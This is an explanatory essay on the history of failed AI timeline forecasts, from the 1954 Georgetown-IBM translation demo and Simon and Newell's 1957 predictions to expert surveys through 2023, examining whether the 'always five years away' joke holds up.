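# Why AI progress is hard to predict: failed timelines and skills people cannot explain

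## What does it mean to say that AI is "always five years away"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do tasks that people need thought to do. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have predicted dates by which machines would match people at all of these tasks, as have company heads and journalists. People joke that human-level AI is always five years away because many of those dates have passed without such machines being built.

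The number of years in the saying varies. Axios (2025), in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, complained of an industry forever promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". Slate (2017), in *In Technology, Everything Is Always "Five to 10 Years Away"*, applied the joke to technology in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often said AI was 15 to 25 years away.

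People also use the joke as an argument. Somebody announces human-level AI by 2030, and somebody else replies that they have heard that one before. Spelled out, the reply contains three claims:

1. The record: past forecasters named dates that were too early.
2. The explanation: they did so because they underestimated how much people do without being aware of doing it.
3. The advice: forecasts made today therefore deserve a discount.

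Any of these could be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Any test of the record depends on whose forecasts are counted. People remember the bold ones, so a sample of famous quotations would miss people like the scientists whom the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed in 1972. Their median estimate put human-level AI 50 years away. *Michie and overoptimism*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out that this was no more optimistic than the surveys of recent decades, although Michie's respondents had seen far fewer years of disappointment.

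Slate offers a competing explanation based on reputation: forecasters avoid dates so close that events could soon prove them wrong, but the distant future is even harder to predict, so they settle somewhere in between. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016 that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may default to 10 to 50 years, because ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when nobody can see a clear path. Either account could explain the same string of missed dates without a theory of unconscious thought.

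How a reader should treat new forecasts depends on why the old ones failed. If forecasters consistently overlook part of the difficulty, a reader should push their dates later. If they are guessing, their dates carry little information, and AI could arrive sooner than predicted as easily as later. If the problem was one way of building AI, a reader may learn little from the old misses about AI built another way.

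### What a forecast has to state

An AI timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI will reach a stated level of ability. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also requires a prediction to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible outcome would show it to be wrong.

The forecast distance is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it predicts. In the joke that AI is "always five years away", the predicted date keeps moving later, so the distance stays the same. For example, someone might have said in 2010 that human-level AI would come in 2015, and in 2015 that it would come in 2020. But if someone said "2030" in 2010 and still says "2030" today, the distance has shrunk from twenty years to about four.

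A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 whose median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060. A forecaster whose median is 2040 sees a 50 percent chance that 2040 will pass without human-level AI, so one such miss is weak evidence of bad judgement. Many misses are stronger evidence, but less strong than they look when they all concern the same event, as when fifty people expected human-level AI by 1990, because the forecasters were probably wrong for overlapping reasons.

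Few past forecasters gave a median date for human-level AI. *AI timeline predictions* describes a database of 257 predictions about AI. It reports that 95 of them "could be construed" as giving a date for human-level AI, and that very few of those stated a 50 percent probability. AI Impacts also lists three surveys that asked for a prediction without asking for a probability. The respondents may have given their 50 percent dates, but it is unclear how they understood the question. Any statistic about past timelines therefore rests partly on someone's interpretation of what the forecasters meant.

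A vague target damages a forecast more than a missing probability does. In a talk in the late 1950s, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, looked forward to machines that could handle a range of problems "coextensive" with the range that human minds face. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* notes that Simon attached no explicit timeline to this. If he had set a date of 2026, a judge who looked at mathematics might say that the forecast had come true, a judge who looked at cooking might say that it had not, and the word "coextensive" would not settle the disagreement. A forecast that a machine will "think like a person" has the same fault.

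In the same talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The title has a known holder, so anyone could look ten years later and see that the forecast had failed. He also expected a computer, in the same ten years, to write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. Settling that forecast is harder, because it depends on which critics are asked and how many, but it may still be possible. Only the chess forecast can be counted without argument. The "coextensive" forecast cannot be counted as a success, but sceptics who collect old quotations tend to forget that it cannot be counted as a miss either.

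Two targets come up constantly in the modern literature. Large expert surveys usually ask about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a severe test because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and its meaning varies with the speaker. Axios uses it interchangeably with "human-level AI" and quotes a definition based on cognitive capabilities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes AGI research as work on autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and he distinguishes it from the recent successes of machine learning. A system that reasons superbly but cannot load a dishwasher might be AGI under the cognitive definition, but it would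 not meet Brooks's and would certainly not be HLMI. Two people can therefore give dates for "AGI" that are decades apart without disagreeing about the technology.

Forecasters also confuse capability, which is what a system can do in a test, with deployment, which is its reliable and permitted use in the world. When Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, he was forecasting deployment, which depends on regulators, insurers and rare accidents as well as on software. A machine can do well in trials for years before anyone deploys it. Deployment can also lead people to overrate what a machine can do on its own. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, now sends humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour, but *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports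 that a person at a central location operates each robot, with help from AI.

The explanation also depends on how people build the machine. In symbolic AI, which dominated the field for its first decades, people write the program's knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In machine learning, a method sets the program's internal numbers from examples or feedback, and nobody writes rules for the task. Suppose a cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance. Someone writing a symbolic program to do the same would have to discover the rules some other way, while someone training a learning system needs examples or a signal of success and may not need her description at all. So the explanation could account well for why forecasts made in 1965 failed and still be a poor guide to forecasts made now.

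### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote the best-known modern paper that combines the record of failed AI timelines with an explanation and advice. MIT Press reprinted it in 2023 in *Mind Design III*, an anthology on the philosophy of AI.

Mitchell starts with self-driving cars, which were supposed to be common by 2020. *The Guardian* predicted in a 2015 headline that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. In 2016, *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Several manufacturers chose the same year, and Musk later predicted a million. None of these predictions came true. Mitchell also lists housekeeping robots and conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that proved harder to build than many people expected.

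Mitchell sees self-driving cars as part of a cycle. A breakthrough brings confident predictions and money (an "AI spring"), then progress stalls and both funding and confidence fall (an "AI winter"). At a panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined the next winter as one in which autonomous vehicles fail to roll, every start-up fails, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. A winter began about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

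The car promises include a newspaper headline, a business publication's projection and a claim by a chief executive whose company sold cars. They show that public promises about AI tend to name dates that are too early, but none of them is a researcher's considered median forecast. The expert medians that Mitchell cites are for 2040 to 2060, so they cannot be checked yet. ChatGPT appeared within two years of the paper, and conversation, one of the items on her list, stopped being an obvious example of what machines cannot do.

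Mitchell traces the overconfidence to four fallacies. One is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so any impressive program is a step toward general intelligence. Admirers described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 this way. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

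Mitchell writes that seeing, chatting and walking down a crowded pavement are the hardest things to automate, while chess and complex mathematical problems have been relatively easier. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, contradicts another assumption, that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines.

McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" describes the fallacy of letting a name mislead us about what a program can do. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND is apt to believe that it understands. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems), since a program can top a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

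Finally, Mitchell rejects the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research on embodied cognition, which ties even abstract concepts to the body and the emotions, and she doubts that computers on the scale of a brain would be enough.

Of Mitchell's four fallacies, only the one about easy and hard things rests directly on people's unawareness of their own thinking. Mitchell writes that AI is harder than people think because they are "largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes". The other three fallacies would mislead forecasters even if everyone had perfect insight into their own minds. Mitchell says the fallacies are "at least in part" the reason for mistaken predictions, and Brooks separately lists seven ways of thinking that lead to them. Unawareness is therefore one of several possible explanations, even in the paper that people most often cite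 for it.

In a forum reply to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Richard Ngo agreed that Moravec's paradox is important and underrated, but made two objections. He thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, given its few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a handful of examples. He also observed that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, other subjects that people find forbidding may be easy too, so a forecaster who relies on human intuitions of difficulty will sometimes predict a date that is much too late. The second objection is more damaging to the advice because it uses Mitchell's own premise to show that the error could be in either direction.

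*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Household robots, however, are still uncommon. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that more than 60% of that half-year's humanoids were for entertainment, performance, data production and research. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption in homes to take years. The saying should therefore be tested against both the machines that came later than people forecast and those that came sooner.

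## What did early AI researchers predict, and how far off were they?

One of the earliest AI forecasts to name a date was about translation. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a method that Georgetown University linguists had devised and IBM staff had programmed. IBM's press release about the demonstration, *701 Translator* (1954), quoted the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert's prediction that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating several languages in "important functional areas".

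The program contained 250 Russian words and six rules. One rule dealt with word order. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the linguists attached the number 21 to *gyeneral* and the number 110 to *mayor*. When the machine came to a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Dostert thought that scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. On that estimate, his team already had six percent of them, so the prediction of "five, perhaps three years" would have seemed less reckless then than it does now.

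Dostert did emphasise that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end of a machine and take an English book out at the other. Hutchins (2004) found that all the press reports recognised how small the experiment was, though they also printed the forecast. Plumb (1954) reported in *The New York Times* that IBM would now design a machine specially for translation, which should be ready within three to five years.

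The five years ended in 1959. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, known as ALPAC and chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the US agencies funding the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes tests in which people read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation. They read 21 percent more slowly than people who had a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. An editor could correct the output, but when the committee tried this, it took as long as translating from scratch.

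The committee also printed some of the 1954 sentences and remarked that they were more readable than machine output from ten years later. The Georgetown team had used simple or selected text, and ALPAC called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging". Government agencies had by then spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In a draft of the committee's findings, Pierce (1965) wrote that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's final report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years.

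ALPAC thought quick success "very unlikely" but gave no later date to replace Dostert's. Victor Yngve, a machine-translation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that nobody knew when success would come.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. This was the talk with the chess and music forecasts, and *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) gives all four of its predictions for the next ten years:

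1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

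Simon later judged his own predictions generously. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an *Omni* interview by Stewart (1994), he claimed that all four predictions except the one about chess had come true by 1967, though he allowed that one could quibble about the word "most" in the psychology prediction. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again.

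IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) points out that the official title was not at stake. In the 1994 interview, Simon admitted to being off "by a factor of four" and said that it would take 40 years in all, which turned out to be exactly right. He explained the error by saying that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came.

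Some people who knew chess well saw the problem with the prediction at once. The chess programmer Hans Berliner recalled laughing at it, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. But chess expertise did not guarantee a good forecast. In about 1973, the chess player David Levy was tempted to speculate that no program would become even an International Master before the turn of the century, as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be…* He thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but he changed his mind within six years.

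The chess prediction mattered because early AI researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field on this belief in his study of old forecasts for Open Philanthropy. The prediction came true late, and Deep Blue's win told researchers little about general intelligence because it relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Gobet recalled in an obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, that Simon was pleased by the result but disappointed by the method.

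Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove a new theorem, but he did not say which one. His and Newell's Logic Theorist had proved theorems in the 1950s, but they came from *Principia Mathematica*, a book on the foundations of logic that already contained proofs of them. The best match Sullivan could think of was the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s. Software at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996, 29 years after Simon's deadline, though the software proved the theorem without having discovered it.

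**Music.** Simon's evidence was two pieces composed with a computer at the University of Illinois: the *Illiac Suite*, by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, and the *Computer Cantata*, by Hiller and Robert Baker. He had played records of them to several professional musicians without identifying the music, and they found it aesthetically interesting. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the 1957 talk at length. In that talk, Simon already told his audience that the Illinois computer composed music and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting". If that is enough to satisfy the prediction, it was almost true on the day he made it. The original wording asked for considerable aesthetic value and for critics' acceptance, and the opinions of a few musicians do not settle whether the pieces had either.

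**Psychology.** Computer models did become influential, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as insisting that programs that simulate human thought are themselves psychological theories, a view they call bold for almost anyone but him. But the prediction was about *most* theories in psychology, and nobody seems to have counted how many are programs. According to Gobet, Simon was disappointed by the end of his life that his kind of psychology was losing ground to neural-network models and then to neuroscience.

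By a strict standard, none of Simon and Newell's predictions had come true by 1967, though the music prediction is open to argument. Later events roughly fit the predictions about chess and the theorem, but they came about thirty years after the deadline.

### Dates for a machine as intelligent as a person

Other researchers predicted when general intelligence itself would arrive. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was the most persistent, making four such predictions in eleven years. Muehlhauser quotes the original passages.

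| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date he named | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | a machine that could take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | more probable than not by the end of the century | up to 35 years |
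| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

In 1959 Good gave his estimate as 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", and the range in the table follows from that. All four dates have passed, and so had the far end of his last range by 2005. His forecasts do not fit the joke about a date that stays the same distance away. Between 1962 and 1970 the date moved back by 16 years, or two years for every year that went by, so he was becoming more cautious. (The targets differ a little, so the comparison is rough.)

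In 1962, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's latent intelligence to cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7, plus or minus 1.0, which is about $500 million with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The estimate is oddly precise, but he stated his uncertainty, which few others did.

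Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within "our lifetime". He was 33 then, and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the prediction was for 1997, when the best-known AI system in the world could only play chess.

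MIT also produced a famous underestimate of a single problem. In July 1966 Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert proposed in a memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, that the laboratory's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". They were to start with balls, bricks and cylinders on plain backgrounds and move on in August to objects such as cups and tools. The final goal was a program that could name what it saw. Programs that reliably name everyday objects in photographs arrived in the 2010s. The memo was a work plan and covered only part of vision, so it was more modest than later retellings suggest. Still, its schedule suggests that Papert did not expect the problem to take over forty years.

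John McCarthy seems to have had similar expectations. By one account that Muehlhauser cites, he founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. He had helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Fifty years later he said the workshop had fallen short of his hopes because "AI is harder than we thought". Armstrong and colleagues judge the Dartmouth proposal to have been wildly inaccurate, but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, because the people making it knew more about the subject than anyone else.

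### Two quotations that need correcting

The best-known of these forecasts may be Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the surrounding passage is about which jobs people would keep, although the quotation alone sounds like a forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 1980. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some other manual work and face-to-face services.

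Simon clearly did not expect machines to do every job more cheaply than people by 1980, as HLMI requires. But he did write that machines would be technologically capable of any work by then, and they were not. The most accurate part of his forecast was his list of the jobs that people would still do. Some 25 years later, in a lecture in *Artificial Intelligence*, Simon said that professors were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers.

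The other quotation is much less trustworthy. It comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", which would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that many of the other researchers he checked with found this somewhat wishful and suggested 15 years.

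Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser also points out errors that anybody can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to a historian of the field, it could barely navigate straight corridors.

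Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor. A fair account would leave out the "three to eight years" prediction and keep the 1967 forecast, which Minsky wrote himself.

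### What their colleagues thought

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent, but their forecasts do not represent the views of all early AI researchers. Most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI, and people who doubted that it was near had less reason to write about it.

The best evidence of wider opinion is a 1972 survey in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years (the total is 101 because of rounding). The first group had turned out to be wrong by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, and few people would say that machines had reached adult human level by then, but the largest group had predicted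 a later date. Michie did not ask how confident people were. His survey also came near the end of the optimistic period, so a survey in 1965 might have had different results.

Some researchers were openly sceptical. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming (programs that search selectively, using rules of thumb) within ten or twenty years. But he thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

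Muehlhauser asked whether the hype would have persuaded him. He guessed that he might well have believed it after fewer than 15 hours of reading, mostly guided by optimists. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods. He admits that it is hard to trust anyone's account of what they would have believed in 1965. But the doubts were in print at the time, so the founders chose optimism when other views were available.

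### The retreat of the 1970s

In a 1973 report to the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He argued that methods which worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time. Some histories date the start of the first AI winter to 1973.

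Historians disagree about how severe the first AI winter was. One leading textbook dates the "dose of reality" from the ALPAC report in 1966. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, people had found that the simple demonstrations did not scale to larger problems.

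All the histories that Muehlhauser read suggest that by the early to mid 1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of promising it. During that decade, many gave up on general problem-solvers and began to write programs that each did one specialised job.

Simon told Stewart that the story of early excitement followed by long disappointment was a myth Dreyfus had started, and that the volume of published research had grown steadily for 35 years. Research may well have grown that way, but this doesn't make the forecasts accurate, because they were about what machines would be able to do.

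### Expert systems and the second wave

The specialised programs, called expert systems, store a large body of knowledge about one field, retrieve the parts that match a given case and draw inferences from them. In Simon's example of medical diagnosis, the program takes a patient's symptoms, finds the diseases that fit, requests further tests to tell them apart and gradually narrows them down to one.

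The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had promised. By then the market for expert systems had also collapsed, largely because their rules were so laborious to write and maintain.

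Muehlhauser concludes that the second wave of AI was mostly about useful products for narrow jobs rather than thinking machines. Part of his evidence is a collection of published forecasts in which he found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the level of the human brain and had little to do with expert systems. The business press was fairly sober as well. *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but went on to describe how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

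Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and the count of three is weaker than it looks because the collection missed several forecasts that he came across in his reading. He thought a further search would uncover many more. A forecast of "intelligent computers" in ten years is also hard to read as a narrow promise. But the leading researchers of the 1980s were not repeating what Simon and Minsky had said in the 1960s. In 1984, Minsky argued that the celebrated new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, and that real advances would have to wait for new ideas.

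AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, at a panel where Drew McDermott described the collapse he feared. He spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and he wanted to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". His warning was one of the better AI forecasts of the decade, since the winter arrived a few years later.

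Most of the failed dates for general intelligence in the record up to 1990 came from a few people between 1956 and 1973, not from new predictions every few years. Muehlhauser identifies that period as the peak of the hype, and several of these people worked together. For most of the next two decades, few experts thought human-level AI might arrive soon, partly because they remembered how the first forecasts had turned out. The early researchers made a very large mistake, but they made it at roughly the same time and for overlapping reasons, so it should count for much less than a dozen independent failures would.

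## Has the predicted date always stayed the same distance away?

The early researchers' dates passed without human-level AI. If the joke is right, forecasters then replaced each failed date with a new one that was just as far off. One way to check is to collect predictions from many decades and compare how far away each predicted date was at the time. Another is to ask similar people the same question every few years and see how the answer changes.

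### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala found their cluster at 15 to 25 years in a database of predictions going back to 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had assembled it by searching the literature. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the database had about as many predictions of one as of the other.

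He had to make a judgement call on some phrases. A 1980 prediction of AI "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint in 1995, or an end date of 2010. The first reading puts AI 15 years away and the second puts it 30 years away, so a few choices like this could make the cluster look bigger or smaller. Armstrong and Sotala published their data and encouraged readers to pick their own dates.

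On Armstrong's readings, 34 of the 95 predictions named a date 16 to 25 years away, which was the most common range. The joke therefore fits about a third of the published predictions, if "five years" is changed to "twenty years". The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were after 2100.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Their forecast distances were similar to those of the other predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had come by then. A 1970 prediction that AI was fifty years away, for example, could not be among the failures. The failed predictions were therefore bound to have fairly short distances, whatever mistakes the forecasters had made.

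The database also includes only people who chose to publish a date. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* says that this probably favours early dates, and that surveys produce somewhat later ones. But the guide gives the joke some support, because it describes the predictions as fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of rather optimistic ones at the very beginning.

A forecaster who thinks the crucial breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year should keep giving the same distance until it comes, so even a perfectly steady distance would not prove that forecasters were foolish.

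### Do people predict AI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, perhaps just in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law were true, older forecasters would expect AI sooner. A 30-year-old might put it fifty years away, and a 70-year-old only fifteen.

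Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, then compared the year each person expected AI with the year that person could expect to die. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases, or 22 percent. Some of those may be coincidences, since a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and thinks AI is twenty years away would fit both the law and the 15-to-25-year cluster. AI Impacts also examined the law and concluded that "it is not true".

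### The column that did not record experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging conclusion was that working on AI seemed to teach people nothing about when it would arrive. They counted 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found that the number of years between making a prediction and the predicted date followed almost the same pattern in both groups.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, discovered that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). She found no column in the published data that recorded who was an expert. She did find a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", and the other 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding came from an error.

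"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power would therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch would count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was classed as an expert, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence, as a non-expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing the same people with themselves.

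The data therefore do not support the finding that experts and laypeople predict alike. Grace thought only about ten entries were obviously in the wrong group, but she considered this enough to make the result uninformative about experts. She also published a new analysis by Armstrong, who had sorted the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general intelligence rather than on other areas of AI.

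| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

About half of the AGI researchers and futurists fit the twenty-year version of the joke, but among AI researchers, nearly as many put AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though the tendency is slight for AI researchers, and he called the data "incredibly sparse".

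The groups may also be less independent than their labels make them look. Muehlhauser points out that most of the sample comes from a few small circles of people, so the 95 predictions represent far fewer than 95 separate judgements.

Newer evidence also suggests that experts and the public can differ a lot. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, people selected for excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2028. All three groups answered the same question, though it set a much narrower target than human-level AI.

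### The same question, asked again

Repeated surveys, unlike a collection of one-off predictions, can show whether people have moved their dates, but only if the question stays the same, and it often has not. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050. They defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier target than HLMI, which covers every task.

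The best series comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has asked nearly identical questions of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The table shows when each survey's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI. The 2019 row comes from a separate study by Zhang and colleagues, who resurveyed 2016 respondents.

| Survey year | Who answered | Median HLMI year | Forecast distance |
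|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | 2016 respondents, asked again | 2076 | 57 years |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 24 years |

The people in the 2019 row had predicted 2062 three years earlier. Their new date, 2076, was 14 years later, so it had moved almost five years for every year that passed, compared with one in the joke. However, the 2019 survey as a whole gave 2060. The gap between 2060 and 2076 may reflect who answered, how the question was worded, or both, so the 2019 row is weak evidence that researchers in general had become more pessimistic.

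The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 38 between 2016 and 2022 mostly because time had passed, not because researchers had grown more optimistic. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* initially reported a 2022 date of 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six of those eight years had already gone by, so the predicted date had moved by only two years, or by one using the later figure of 2060.

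In the roughly one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, the predicted date came forward by 13 years, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and this probably contributed to the change. But the survey cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other new systems, or from the effect of having a larger and partly different group of respondents.

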